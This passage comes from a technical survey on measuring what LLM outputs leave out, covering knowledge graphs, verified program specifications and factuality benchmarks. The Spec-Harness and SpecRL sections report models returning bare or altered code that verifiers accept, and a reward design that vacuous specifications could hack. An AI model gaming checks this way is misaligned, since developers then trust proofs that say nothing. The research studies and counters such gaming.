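Giving the model the original text has a similar effect. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares a new method of building graphs with an existing one, KGGen, on 242 questions about Wikipedia articles. When the model saw only triples, it answered 70.7% of the questions correctly with the new method's graphs and 60.7% with KGGen's, a difference of 24 questions. When it also saw the source passages, it answered 83.9% and 82.2% correctly, a difference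 of four questions. A developer who tested only with the passages would conclude that the two methods were nearly equal.

A useful control is to ask the same model the same questions without a graph. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues include a measure of this kind from earlier work. It takes how well evidence supports the answers given with the triples and subtracts how well it supports the answers given without them. Harder questions, or questions about facts more recent than the model's training data, would also be more difficult for the model to answer without the graph.

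### Connected graphs

Developers can also examine a graph's structure without asking any questions. A common measure is the share of entities in the largest connected part, which is the largest group where a path of triples links every pair of entities. If no path joins two facts, software cannot combine them by following the graph.

Chen and colleagues had seven language models build graphs from 17 research articles on children's mental well-being. GPT-4.1 graded the triples from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for comprehensiveness (how fully they cover the facts in the text). Each model then split compound entities into parts and linked specific entities to more general ones. The table gives the grades for the original triples and the size of each graph's largest connected part before and after these two steps.

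| Model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Largest part, original triples | Largest part, after extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.83 | 4.95 | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.64 | 4.88 | 15.9% | 73.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.59 | 4.83 | 14.9% | 32.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.57 | 4.88 | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4.45 | 4.63 | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.41 | 4.62 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
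| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.98 | 4.28 | 13.7% | 66.5% |

GPT-5.4 had the best grades but the most fragmented graph. Its original triples contained 10,307 entities but only 6,601 links, and connecting them all would take at least 10,306 links. The largest connected part had only about 40 entities. Llama 4 Maverick had the worst grades, but two-thirds of its final graph was connected.

Specific wording is one likely cause of fragmentation. In this study, an entity could be as long as "infant television viewing at 12 months of age". Such a phrase preserves the finding accurately but seldom recurs word for word in another triple. A vague entity such as "television" would recur more often and connect more facts.

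Connectivity is therefore an unreliable measure of informativeness. Chen and colleagues caution that a very connected graph may contain false links, and recommend inspecting it by hand. Links that are true but obvious are also a problem. Suppose a graph has 100 triples that share no entities, and 80 of them are valid. A developer then adds a triple of the form (*x*, is_a, thing) for each of the graph's 200 entities.

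| Measure | Original graph | With the obvious triples |
|---|---|---|
| Valid triples | 80 of 100 (80%) | 280 of 300 (93%) |
| Entities in the largest connected part | 2 of 200 (1%) | 201 of 201 (100%) |
| Entities with only one link | 200 of 200 (100%) | 0 of 201 (0%) |
| Valid triples that say something | 80 | 80 |

The graph now scores very well on both validity and structure, although it contains no new information. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues treat a large share of entities with at most one link as a warning sign, and the additions remove that sign. Their redundancy measure, which counts triples that duplicate or follow from others, would probably not catch the additions because each has a different head. They acknowledge the related limit that a structural measure cannot distinguish a correct path from a spurious one.

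Their measure of source coverage has a similar gap. It counts a passage as covered if the system extracted at least one triple from it with high confidence, even if that triple is obvious. Grading a whole graph prevents a system from scoring well with trivial triples only if the grade also depends on particular facts.

### Recovering facts from the source

Mo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *KGGen*, designed such a test, called MINE, to accompany their graph builder. They had a language model write 100 articles of about 1,000 words on varied topics and list 15 facts from each. The team checked by hand that every fact was accurate and in the article. The test then looks for each fact in the graph that a system built from the article:

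1. Software finds the entities in the graph that are closest in meaning to the fact.
2. It collects everything within two links of those entities.
3. An LLM judge decides whether the fact follows from the collected triples alone.

The score is the share of the 15 facts that the judge can recover. KGGen averaged 66.1%, compared with 47.8% for the graph builder in Microsoft's GraphRAG software and 29.8% for OpenIE, an older program that doesn't use a large language model.

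One of the facts was that decentralization gives users of cryptocurrencies more control over their funds. KGGen's graph included the triples (cryptocurrencies, are, decentralized) and (cryptocurrencies, provide control over, funds), and the judge accepted these. Neither triple states that decentralization leads to control, so the judgment was somewhat lenient. The other two graphs contained longer descriptions of cryptocurrencies but nothing about control, and they failed.

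Counting links can mislead. Mo and colleagues found that OpenIE often turned words such as "it" and "are" into entities, and that these were among the best connected in its graphs although they carried no useful information.

An obvious triple raises the MINE score only if it helps the judge recover one of the listed facts, but it could do this indirectly. If every entity were linked to "thing", any two entities would be at most two links apart, and the software might include the whole graph in what the judge sees. For a graph of one short article, that could make more facts recoverable. The benefit may be small in practice, since OpenIE scored lowest even though its empty entities were well connected.

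MINE measures coverage, not precision, so a graph could contain many false triples without losing points, as long as it also contained the 15 facts. The test works best alongside an item-level score, which can detect false triples but not missing facts. Results also depend on the language model that builds the graph. Chen and colleagues list MINE scores for KGGen of 44% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66% with GPT-4o and 73% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their own method scored 83% with GPT-4o.

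In *MEDAKA*, Sengupta, Selby and colleagues (2025) built a knowledge graph from about 13,000 drug leaflets published by Ireland's medicines regulator, then checked both its single facts and the graph as a whole. Human checkers graded 3,549 triples from 100 leaflets and found 96.6% correct, 2.5% partly correct and 0.9% wrong. An LLM judge with access to the leaflets gave nearly the same totals, with 96.9% correct.

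The team read ten leaflets in full to find relations missing from the graph. The leaflets contained 619 relations of the kinds the graph should record, and the graph lacked 79 of them, for a recall of 87.2%. The precision of 96.6% does not count these omissions. Because reading for omissions is slow, the team measured recall on a tenth as many leaflets as precision.

Sengupta and colleagues also compared the kinds of information in MEDAKA with those in six other biomedical graphs and databases. Only MEDAKA had warnings, contraindications (reasons not to take a drug), inactive ingredients, storage instructions and physical descriptions. This comparison reveals gaps that checking single triples cannot, but it is coarse, because a database gets a "yes" for a kind of information whether it has one such fact or thousands.

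MEDAKA's design allows fewer obvious triples than GraphMERT's. Every triple must have a drug as its head and use one of nine relations, such as a side effect or an ingredient, so a triple like (diabetes, is_a, disease) cannot appear. The judge also caught some answers that were too coarse. For example, it marked iron as only a partly correct ingredient of the drug OxyNorm because the leaflet listed iron oxide. However, because the list of relations is fixed, the graph cannot record anything outside it.

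### Scene graphs and the relation "on"

Measuring recall does not help much if the list of expected facts is full of vague ones. Computer vision researchers ran into this problem before language models were commonly used to build graphs. A scene graph describes a picture with triples such as (person, riding, bicycle). The usual score was the share of human-annotated triples that appeared among a system's top 50 or 100 guesses.

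Annotators often choose simple relations such as "on" and "has". Tang, Niu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training* that systems trained on such labels learn to do the same. A system may reduce people walking, sitting or lying on a beach to (human, on, beach). The triple is true, and guessing "on" is usually the best way to raise recall because it is so common in the labels.

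Researchers responded by also reporting mean recall, which is the average of the recall scores for each relation. Suppose the annotators wrote 90 triples with "on", five with "walking on" and five with "lying on". A system that always guesses "on" has an ordinary recall of 90%. Its recall for the three relations is 100%, 0% and 0%, so its mean recall is 33%.

Tang and colleagues also adjusted a trained system's predictions by estimating what relation it would predict without information about how the objects looked, then subtracting that estimate from its actual prediction. Mean recall rose and ordinary recall fell, because the system gave more specific relations even where the annotators had written only "on". A person might prefer "walking on", but ordinary recall counts it as a miss.

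## Program specifications that are proved correct but say little

A program verifier is software that accepts a statement about a program only if it can prove that the statement holds for every input the statement covers. Verifiers still accept statements that are true of any program, so researchers can use them to study trivial statements separately from errors in judging.

### What a specification can leave open

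A specification is a set of formal statements about what a program does. Its preconditions define which inputs it covers, and its postconditions define what must be true of the result. In the Java Modeling Language (JML), a notation for specifying Java programs, postconditions begin with "ensures". The postcondition "ensures true" holds whatever the program does, so a verifier always accepts a vacuous specification like this.

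Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, give a less extreme example. The program changeCase swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a specification for it, and the verifier OpenJML proved that the program satisfies both parts:

- The precondition is that the input lies between "A" and "z" in the computer's ordering of characters. Capital letters come first in this range, then a few symbols, then small letters.
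- The postcondition is that if the input is a small letter, the result is a capital letter.

| Input | What changeCase returns | What the specification allows |
|---|---|---|
| b | B | Any capital letter |
| B | b | Any character |
| _ | _ | Any character |
| + | + | Not covered, because the precondition excludes it |

The specification would still hold if the program turned every lowercase letter into "Q" and every uppercase letter into a question mark. Fixing it requires a postcondition that rules out more outputs and a precondition that rules out fewer inputs.

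This vagueness matters when one program calls another, because the verifier relies on the called program's specification and ignores its code, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SpecRL*. A programmer who needs to prove that "b" becomes "B" cannot do so from changeCase's specification, although the code does exactly that.

### An audit of verified specifications

To find out how common weak specifications are, Misu and colleagues used 11 prompts to have six language models write JML for 782 short Java programs from two benchmarks, SpecGenBench and FormalBench. They also ran two older tools, Houdini and Daikon, on the same programs. OpenJML verified the specifications from 14,936 of roughly 53,000 attempts, or about 28%.

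Of those 14,936 verified specifications, 3,395 (22.7%) had no postcondition. The two older tools produced only 134 of these. In 1,888 cases, the model returned the bare program with no JML, and the verifier accepted it because there was nothing to disprove. One combination of model and prompt appeared to succeed on 38.5% of FormalBench, but all 255 of its successes were bare programs. In 840 verified cases (5.6%), the model had altered the code, so the proof applied to a different program.

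Measuring how much the other postconditions rule out is harder. Spec-Harness, the team's tool, takes five inputs for each program and their correct outputs. For each input, it also generates up to five wrong outputs, such as the correct number plus 1 or minus 2. It then uses OpenJML to prove whether the specification accepts or rejects each output. A good postcondition accepts the right outputs and rejects the wrong ones, while "ensures true" accepts them all. Two further scores, computed similarly, measure whether the precondition admits valid inputs and excludes those that make the program fail.

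The next table covers 14,934 verified specifications. The team left out two for a program without usable test outputs.

| Result | Share of verified specifications |
|---|---|
| Accepts at least 75% of right outputs | 65.2% |
| Rejects at least 75% of wrong outputs | 40.1% |
| Does both | 35.6% |
| Accepts every right output but rejects under 25% of wrong ones | 18.9% |

The 65.2% looks too low, because a proved postcondition should hold on every valid run. Most of the shortfall comes from a scoring rule that gives zero to any specification without a postcondition or with altered code, and these make up 25.7% of the total. About 48% of the rest passed both tests, or 35.6% of the total. That figure is rough, because two doctoral students rated 100 of the specifications and agreed with the tool on only 67. The 22.7% without a postcondition is a simple count that doesn't depend on these tests.

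Houdini had the highest verification rates, at 94.2% on SpecGenBench and 66.9% on FormalBench, but its postconditions passed both tests on only 2% and 0% of the programs, respectively. Houdini generates many candidate statements from templates and deletes those that the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. A statement about what happens when a number is both above 5 and below 3 is easy to prove, because no number meets the condition. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input.

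### Vacuity detection in hardware

Hardware engineers ran into this problem long before language models wrote specifications. They use model checking, in which software examines every possible sequence of events in a design. *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* gives the example of a rule that an acknowledgment follows every request. A design that never sends a request satisfies this rule, but the design or the rule probably needs fixing.

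In the 1990s, Beer and colleagues introduced vacuity detection to catch such cases. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes the general method, in which a tool alters the rule and checks the design again. Suppose the tool replaces "an acknowledgment follows every request" with "something impossible follows every request". If the design still passes, it never sends requests, so the acknowledgment played no part in the original result.

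Some vacuity warnings are not useful. For example, a rule about error signals might hold vacuously because the design never produces errors, which is good. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard every vacuity found in practice as a problem. Some definitions of vacuity also require slow algorithms, so a user may wait a long time for an unhelpful result.

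Vacuity detection finds parts of a specification that have no effect, but not parts that are missing. In the changeCase specification, the rule about small letters has an effect, since a program that returned "b" unchanged would violate it. Vacuity detection would not reveal that the rule about capital letters is missing.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing can find missing rules because it alters the program and leaves the specification alone. Programmers originally used it to evaluate software tests. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, apply it to specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

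1. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing "+" with "−" or deleting a line. The altered program is a mutant.
2. The verifier checks the mutant against the original specification.
3. If the check fails, the specification has "killed" the mutant. If the mutant passes, it is "alive", and the specification may be too weak.
4. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

One of their examples is a program that returns the elements two arrays have in common. Its specification requires every element of the result to be in both arrays. When the tool deletes the lines that add elements, the program always returns an empty list. The verifier still accepts it, because the specification doesn't require the result to include every shared element. Adding that requirement fixes the problem.

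Amaral and colleagues ran the tool on 794 real Dafny programs and examined 284 surviving mutants by hand. They found five weak specifications. A surviving mutant doesn't always indicate a weakness, because some mutations don't change the program's behavior. No correct specification could reject these equivalent mutants.

*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) turns the idea into a score for JML. This score, the completeness rate, is the share of a program's mutants that fail verification. Misu and colleagues computed it for several specifications of changeCase, using 33 mutants.

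| Specification of changeCase | Completeness rate | Mutants that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Empty ("ensures true") | 0.09 | 3 |
| The language model's | 0.36 | 12 |
| The same without its precondition | 0.39 | 13 |
| Exact for every input | 0.94 | 31 |

The score ranks the specifications correctly, but the empty specification scores above 0 because OpenJML could not prove a routine range check in some of the mutated code, a failure unrelated to the specification. The exact specification cannot reach 1 because two of the mutants are equivalent to the original.

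Misu and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. Among the 55 specifications for which the rate was defined, the postcondition had rejected the mutant in only 27% of the failures. Timeouts accounted for 32% and other verification failures for 40%. The completeness rate still agreed well with human ratings of completeness, with a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.45 for Spec-Harness's own measure. The rate is useful for ranking specifications, but it doesn't show which part of a specification a model should change to improve it.

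The completeness rate also covers only specifications that pass the verifier. In Le-Cong and colleagues' tests, CodeLlama-34B had a completeness rate of 100% but a verification success rate of 0.1%. With 700 programs, that is about one success, so the 100% is probably based on a single specification. When the prompt included two worked examples, the success rate rose to 5.3% and the completeness rate fell to 60.3%. FActScore has a similar weakness because it leaves refusals out of the average.

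*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) avoids this by scoring every attempt. Its 420 tasks come from 121 open-source Python and Java projects. A set of postconditions counts as correct if the original program never violates it in testing, and as complete if it also catches every mutant. Unlike a proof, testing covers only the inputs tried.

| Model | Correct | Complete | Share of correct sets that are complete |
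|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 33% |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% | 44% |

Claude wrote correct postconditions more often than GPT-5 but complete ones less often, so a benchmark that measured only correctness would have ranked Claude higher. Zhang and Zhai examined 50 mutants that correct postconditions from these two models had missed. In 78% of the cases, the postcondition put only weak limits on the returned value, such as its type or a broad range. Over a third of the cases involved simple values such as numbers, so complicated outputs were not the main difficulty.

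Many incorrect postconditions came from misuse of the specification language. When the prompt included a short guide to the language, Claude's correctness rose from 62.9% to 81.4%, but its completeness rose only from 20.7% to 28.3%. Most of the additional correct postconditions were therefore incomplete.

### Rewarding a specification for what it rejects

Huang and colleagues trained models with a reward that depends partly on completeness. They ran each Dafny program on some inputs, recorded the outputs and had a language model propose plausible wrong outputs. For example, the program Max returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. Specification A covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. Specification B covers every list and also requires the result to be in the list when the list isn't empty.

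| Input | Right output | Wrong output | Does A reject it? | Does B reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | No | Yes |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | No | Yes |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Empty list | −1 | 99 | No | No |

A verifier can accept both specifications, but A rejects one of the four wrong outputs and B rejects three. Adding a rule for empty lists would catch the fourth.

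A model's output earns 0.05 if it contains Dafny code, another 0.15 if the code compiles and another 0.30 if the verifier accepts it. If the verifier accepts it, the output can earn up to 0.50 more, in proportion to the wrong outputs that the specification rejects. Under these rules alone, the vacuous specification "ensures true" would earn 0.50, while a serious specification that the verifier could not prove would earn 0.20. To prevent this reward hacking, the team gives vacuous specifications zero.

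They tested the models on 232 longer programs not used in training. The table gives results for the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters. The baseline reward replaces the last 0.50 with an all-or-nothing bonus for a specification at least as strong as an existing one.

| Training | Specifications verified | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 5.4% | 18.2% |
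| Baseline reward | 7.8% | 17.6% |
| Completeness reward | 10.4% | 24.3% |

The completeness reward improved both measures. Huang and colleagues think verification improved because a program is easier to verify when the specifications of the programs it calls are stronger. The last column apparently includes specifications that failed verification, so it doesn't measure how informative the proved ones were.

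Experiments on a smaller model show why the reward needs both parts. The share of wrong outputs rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1% without the completeness term. It rose to 29.4% without credit for verification, but fewer specifications then passed the verifier than before reinforcement learning. A contradictory postcondition would reject every output, right or wrong, just as a contradiction has the highest content on Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures.

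The baseline reward used existing specifications, some of which were weak. For a program that searches a list for a name, the existing specification rejected two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained with the baseline reward wrote a specification that rejected five. This earned full marks, so the reward did not encourage a stronger one. The model trained with the completeness reward wrote a specification that rejected all eight.

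Feedback can also help without further training. Misu and colleagues gave three coding agents access to a verifier, then repeated the tasks with both the verifier and Spec-Harness scores. Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Codex and the team's own agent, VeriAct, ran on gpt-6.1-sol. The team calculated the final scores from test cases the agents had not seen. A specification counted as "adequate" if it passed the verifier, accepted at least 75% of correct outputs and rejected at least 75% of incorrect ones.

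| Agent and benchmark (120 programs each) | Adequate, without → with scores | Verified, without → with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, SpecGenBench | 52% → 62% | 86% → 74% |
| Codex, SpecGenBench | 60% → 75% | 88% → 88% |
| VeriAct, SpecGenBench | 57% → 63% | 90% → 88% |
| Claude Code, FormalBench sample | 23% → 28% | 68% → 45% |
| Codex, FormalBench sample | 25% → 41% | 74% → 69% |
| VeriAct, FormalBench sample | 25% → 28% | 87% → 68% |

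The share of adequate specifications rose in all six comparisons, but only Codex's two gains and Claude Code's gain on SpecGenBench were statistically significant. Verification rates fell in five of the six, because a stronger postcondition is harder to prove and the agents had only ten tool calls per task. A developer who looked only at verification rates would conclude that the feedback was harmful.

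### Proving that a specification is weak or strong

A mutation score is an estimate, because it depends on which mutants the tool makes. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score with evidence that anyone can recheck. In that paper, a specification is strong if it allows exactly one output for every input it covers, and weak if it allows more than one for some input.

Their tool certifies that a specification is weak by finding a second program that satisfies it and an input for which that program and the original give different outputs. One program in their dataset computes how many rungs must be added to a ladder so that no step is too high, but its postcondition requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 also passes the verifier, although the original returns 462 for a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of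 1.

To certify that a specification is strong, the tool uses Dafny to prove, from the specification alone and not the code, that two runs of the program on the same input must produce equal outputs. If the proof succeeds, the specification allows only one output for each input.

The team obtained certificates for all 3,910 programs in its dataset, of which 3,323 had weak specifications and 587 had strong ones. DafnyCert produced 3,570 of the certificates automatically. People wrote four of the others, an AI agent wrote the remaining 336, and the same checking program accepted them all.

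Mutation scores did poorly on the difficult cases. DafnyCert computed a mutation score for 324 of the programs that it could not certify automatically. Of the 72 with strong specifications, 61 scored below 100% because of equivalent mutants. Another 21 programs scored 100% despite having weak specifications.

The certificates also exposed errors in existing labels. In VeriEquivBench, a language model had written specifications that were meant to be strong or weak. Among files with a single program, 252 of the 359 specifications labeled "strong" (70.2%) were weak. People did better in another benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, but still labeled 19 weak specifications as strong.

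A certificate does not show whether a specification is good. A strong specification can describe the wrong behavior exactly, and Silva and colleagues found a strong one that did not match its task. A weak specification may be fine if the task has several acceptable answers. The label "weak" applies to everything from "ensures true" to a specification that allows more than one output for just a single input. Because the definition of strength ignores inputs outside the precondition, a specification of Max that covered only empty lists would count as strong.

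### Why the method is hard to copy in prose

These methods work because testers can get the correct answers by running the program. For example, running changeCase on "b" gives "B", so a tester knows that "C" is wrong without compiling a list of facts. There is no equivalent way to find out what a biography should contain.

A researcher could imitate mutation testing by altering known facts about Michael Collins (changing Apollo 11 to Apollo 12, for example) and counting how many of the alterations a biography contradicts. "Collins was a person" would contradict none of them. But someone would first have to choose the facts, as with checklist rewards and the MINE test for knowledge graphs. A summary's source document could supply the facts, though someone would still have to decide which ones mattered.

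Certificates of specification strength would be even harder to reproduce for factual text. DafnyCert requires a program that always gives the same output for the same input, so that a specification can determine the single correct output. A question such as "Who was Michael Collins?" has many good answers, and no biography could rule out every false statement about his life.

Part of the method would carry over to biographies. A mutation test grades all the postconditions together, so a postcondition that follows from the others rejects nothing new and doesn't raise the score. Similarly, if a test counted how many altered facts a whole biography contradicts, obvious padding wouldn't raise the score.

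## Comparing language models on coverage as well as accuracy

Developers of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing language models, usually have to choose which facts matter before they can score what an answer leaves out.

TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced in 2021, grades each answer separately for truth and informativeness. The informativeness grade is necessary because "I have no comment" contains no false claim and therefore counts as true. A model that gave this reply to every question would score 100% for truth and 0% for informativeness.

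Counting refusals against a model can change its rank. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, asked 15 models 2,104 short factual questions without letting them search the web. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 67.6% of them. It ranked seventh for accuracy on the questions it attempted, with 49.6% correct, but fourteenth on all the questions, with 16.0% correct.

### Counting correct claims

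Long answers vary in how informative they are, so they need a finer measure than yes or no. Wei and colleagues designed F1@K to provide one and tested it in 2024 on LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests on 38 topics, using SAFE to check the claims. According to *FactAlign* (2024), researchers who follow this procedure also add a line to each request asking for as many details and examples as possible. The scores therefore reflect how much detail a model can supply when asked, rather than how much it includes by default.

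The original results are now only of historical interest, but they show that the ranking changes when coverage is counted. *HalluLens* lists Claude 3 Haiku with the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5%. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64 and F1@178, at 95.0% and 66.4%. If every answer resembled the average one, these figures would imply about 39 correct claims per answer from Claude 3 Haiku and about 93 from GPT-4 Turbo.

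VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also uses F1@K but counts only verifiable claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer found that SAFE's relevance check sometimes threw out verifiable claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) reports that they set *K* at the median number of supported claims across all the models' answers in a subject area. About half the answers therefore get full recall, however much they leave out.

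Counting facts also doesn't account for differences between questions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *VeriFact* that a fixed *K* can overstate coverage on simple questions and understate it on complex ones.

### Listing the facts an answer should contain

To measure coverage, an evaluator can list the relevant facts and count how many an answer conveys. Matching claims to facts is difficult because, as *LongRecall* (2025) explains, several claims may together express one listed fact. An answer with 30 claims has over a billion possible combinations of claims, so a program cannot try them all.

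The list can come from retrieved documents, or from people who write or check it. Search researchers have used the second method since 2003, when Ellen Voorhees introduced "nuggets" at TREC, a series of evaluations for search systems. A nugget is a small piece of information that helps answer a question. Assessors label each nugget "vital" if a good answer needs it and "okay" if it is good to have but not necessary.

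Nuggets resemble the claims in decompose-then-verify, but they come from a pool of documents about the question instead of from the answer under test, so making more claims in an answer doesn't add nuggets to the list. TREC's retrieval-augmented generation track has tested AutoNuggetizer, a program that uses a language model to extract the nuggets, label them and match them to answers.

### Weighting facts by importance

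In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) used a program to retrieve documents for each question, extract a list of facts with a language model, and merge near-duplicates. They prompted the model to avoid general statements that apply to many things, which should keep most obvious facts off the list. They also graded the importance of each fact.

A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the topic). With *α* and *β* setting the weight of each rating, the formulas are:

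importance = *α* × (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + *β* × (salience − 1) ÷ 4

weighted recall = (total importance of the facts covered) ÷ (total importance of all listed facts)

Suppose a list for Michael Collins had four facts with these invented ratings, and *α* and *β* were both 1.

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flew on Apollo 11 as Command Module Pilot | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
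| Joined NASA in 1963 | 4 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Name of childhood dog | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Was a person | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |

An answer with only the first fact has a plain recall of 25% and a weighted recall of 57%. An answer with only the last two facts has a plain recall of 50% and a weighted recall of 7%. Weighting corrects the problem with Core, which would count the fact about the dog as much as the one about the flight to the Moon. But the weights don't apply to precision, so padding an answer with obvious claims that the evidence supports could still raise a combined score.

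Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies, LongFact, and LongForm (a set of requests based on existing documents). They conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on recall, but their unweighted results support this on only two of the three sets.

| Model | Biographies, precision / recall | LongFact, precision / recall | LongForm, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
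| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% / 5.0% | 35.9% / 30.3% | 22.7% / 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0% / 9.9% | 34.4% / 31.8% | 27.7% / 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.3% / 3.0% | 36.5% / 34.7% | 20.1% / 4.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9% / 4.8% | 35.5% / 37.9% | 20.7% / 6.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3% / 9.1% | 38.6% / 42.6% | 33.4% / 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1% / 10.9% | 28.6% / 44.4% | 24.5% / 8.3% |

Every model has higher precision than recall on biographies and LongForm. On LongFact, recall is higher than precision for three of the six models and on average. According to the study's text, GPT-4o mini had the lowest precision and highest recall on LongFact, but in the study's figures Gemini did. Gemini wrote about 60 claims per LongFact answer but covered fewer than half the facts in lists that averaged 7.4 facts each. GPT-4o mini had nearly the same recall with about 38 claims.

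The comparison between precision and recall also depends on how much evidence the program retrieves. A precision of 6% to 14% on biographies is implausibly low, even for small models. Most of the failed claims were unsupported by the retrieved documents, not contradicted by them. Retrieving more documents would probably raise precision by supporting more claims, and lower recall by adding facts to the list.

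The study finds that models cover the few most important facts more reliably than the full list. This suggests that unweighted recall, which counts every fact equally, makes answers look worse than they are.

### When the missing fact is the answer

A fact's importance matters most when a question has a single answer. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write paragraph-long answers to 6,733 questions. GPT-4o then produced two altered versions of each answer, one without the most important fact and one with that fact falsified. When the question is which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the first version omits the sentence that identifies his tribe as the Apache, and the second changes "Apache" to "Sioux" in that sentence but leaves a later mention of the Apache in place.

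The team labeled claims and nuggets by importance and computed precision and recall using only the vital ones. The table covers questions with a single answer.

| Measure | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision, vital claims only | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall, all nuggets | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Recall, vital nuggets only | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

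Removing the answer to the question from a response left its FActScore essentially unchanged. Limiting precision to vital claims made it much better at detecting a false answer, but no better at detecting a missing one. Only recall fell clearly when the answer was removed.

Limiting precision to vital claims should also remove most of the reward for padding. In one example, the labeling model marked the claim that something "is a song" as less important, so it would not count. On average, only about four of the 22 claims in a single-answer response were vital.

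The method works much worse on open-ended requests such as biographies. When GPT-4o falsified the key fact in those answers, vital precision fell by 7 points, compared with 5 for FActScore. Wanner and colleagues explain that nobody has established whether a person's occupation, birthplace or achievements matter most, so the labeling model marks many claims as vital. A stricter check, which flags any answer that misses a vital nugget, flagged 87% of the original open-ended answers and 91% of those with the key fact removed, so it barely distinguished between them.

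### Lists from models and lists from people

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, FactRBench, shows how much recall depends on who supplies the list of facts. For 649 of its 1,096 questions, which people had asked chatbots, the team had four language models write answers and kept every fact that passed a check against web pages. For the other 447, which came from moderated Reddit forums such as r/AskHistorians, the team took the facts from highly rated human answers.

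One example is a question about why English is not the official language of the United States, although official documents are written in it. Llama 3.1 70B replied that English is the most widely spoken language but has no official status. Everything in the reply was correct, so its precision was 100%, but it didn't explain why English has no official status, and its recall was 34%.

The team tested 12 models, all now old. These five are typical of the stronger ones.

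| Model | Precision, chatbot questions | Recall, list from models | Precision, Reddit questions | Recall, list from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 77.1% | 80.7% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.5% | 70.7% | 79.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3% | 69.4% | 75.4% | 15.9% |
| Mistral 123B | 85.2% | 67.3% | 77.9% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.1% | 62.8% | 79.4% | 16.9% |

Across both groups, Qwen2.5 32B ranked third of the 12 models on precision and seventh on recall, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked seventh on precision and third on recall.

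GPT-4o had the highest recall on the lists from models, but Liu and colleagues note that its score may be inflated because it helped write them. On the lists from people, Gemini 1.5 Flash came first by a small margin. Models being scored on lists they helped write is not the main reason recall dropped from 77% to 17%, because Mistral and Qwen did not contribute to the lists and their recall fell almost as steeply. More likely, models tend to mention the same facts as one another, while people mention different ones. The questions also differ between the two groups of lists, which could account for part of the drop.

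### Disqualifying answers that ignore the request

Some benchmarks use no list and simply reject answers that say too little. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FACTS Grounding, in which a model answers a request about a document of up to 32,000 tokens. An answer counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support, so a vague sentence would score well under that rule alone.

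Language models therefore also judge whether each answer sufficiently addresses the request. An answer that doesn't is ineligible and counts as inaccurate. For example, a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a report full of statistics and case studies. The model replies that wind energy is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". This is consistent with the report but ineligible because it gives no specifics.

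| Model | Before disqualification | After disqualification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75.3% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.2% | 71.0% |
| o1-mini | 62.5% | 62.0% |
| o1-preview | 62.1% | 61.7% |

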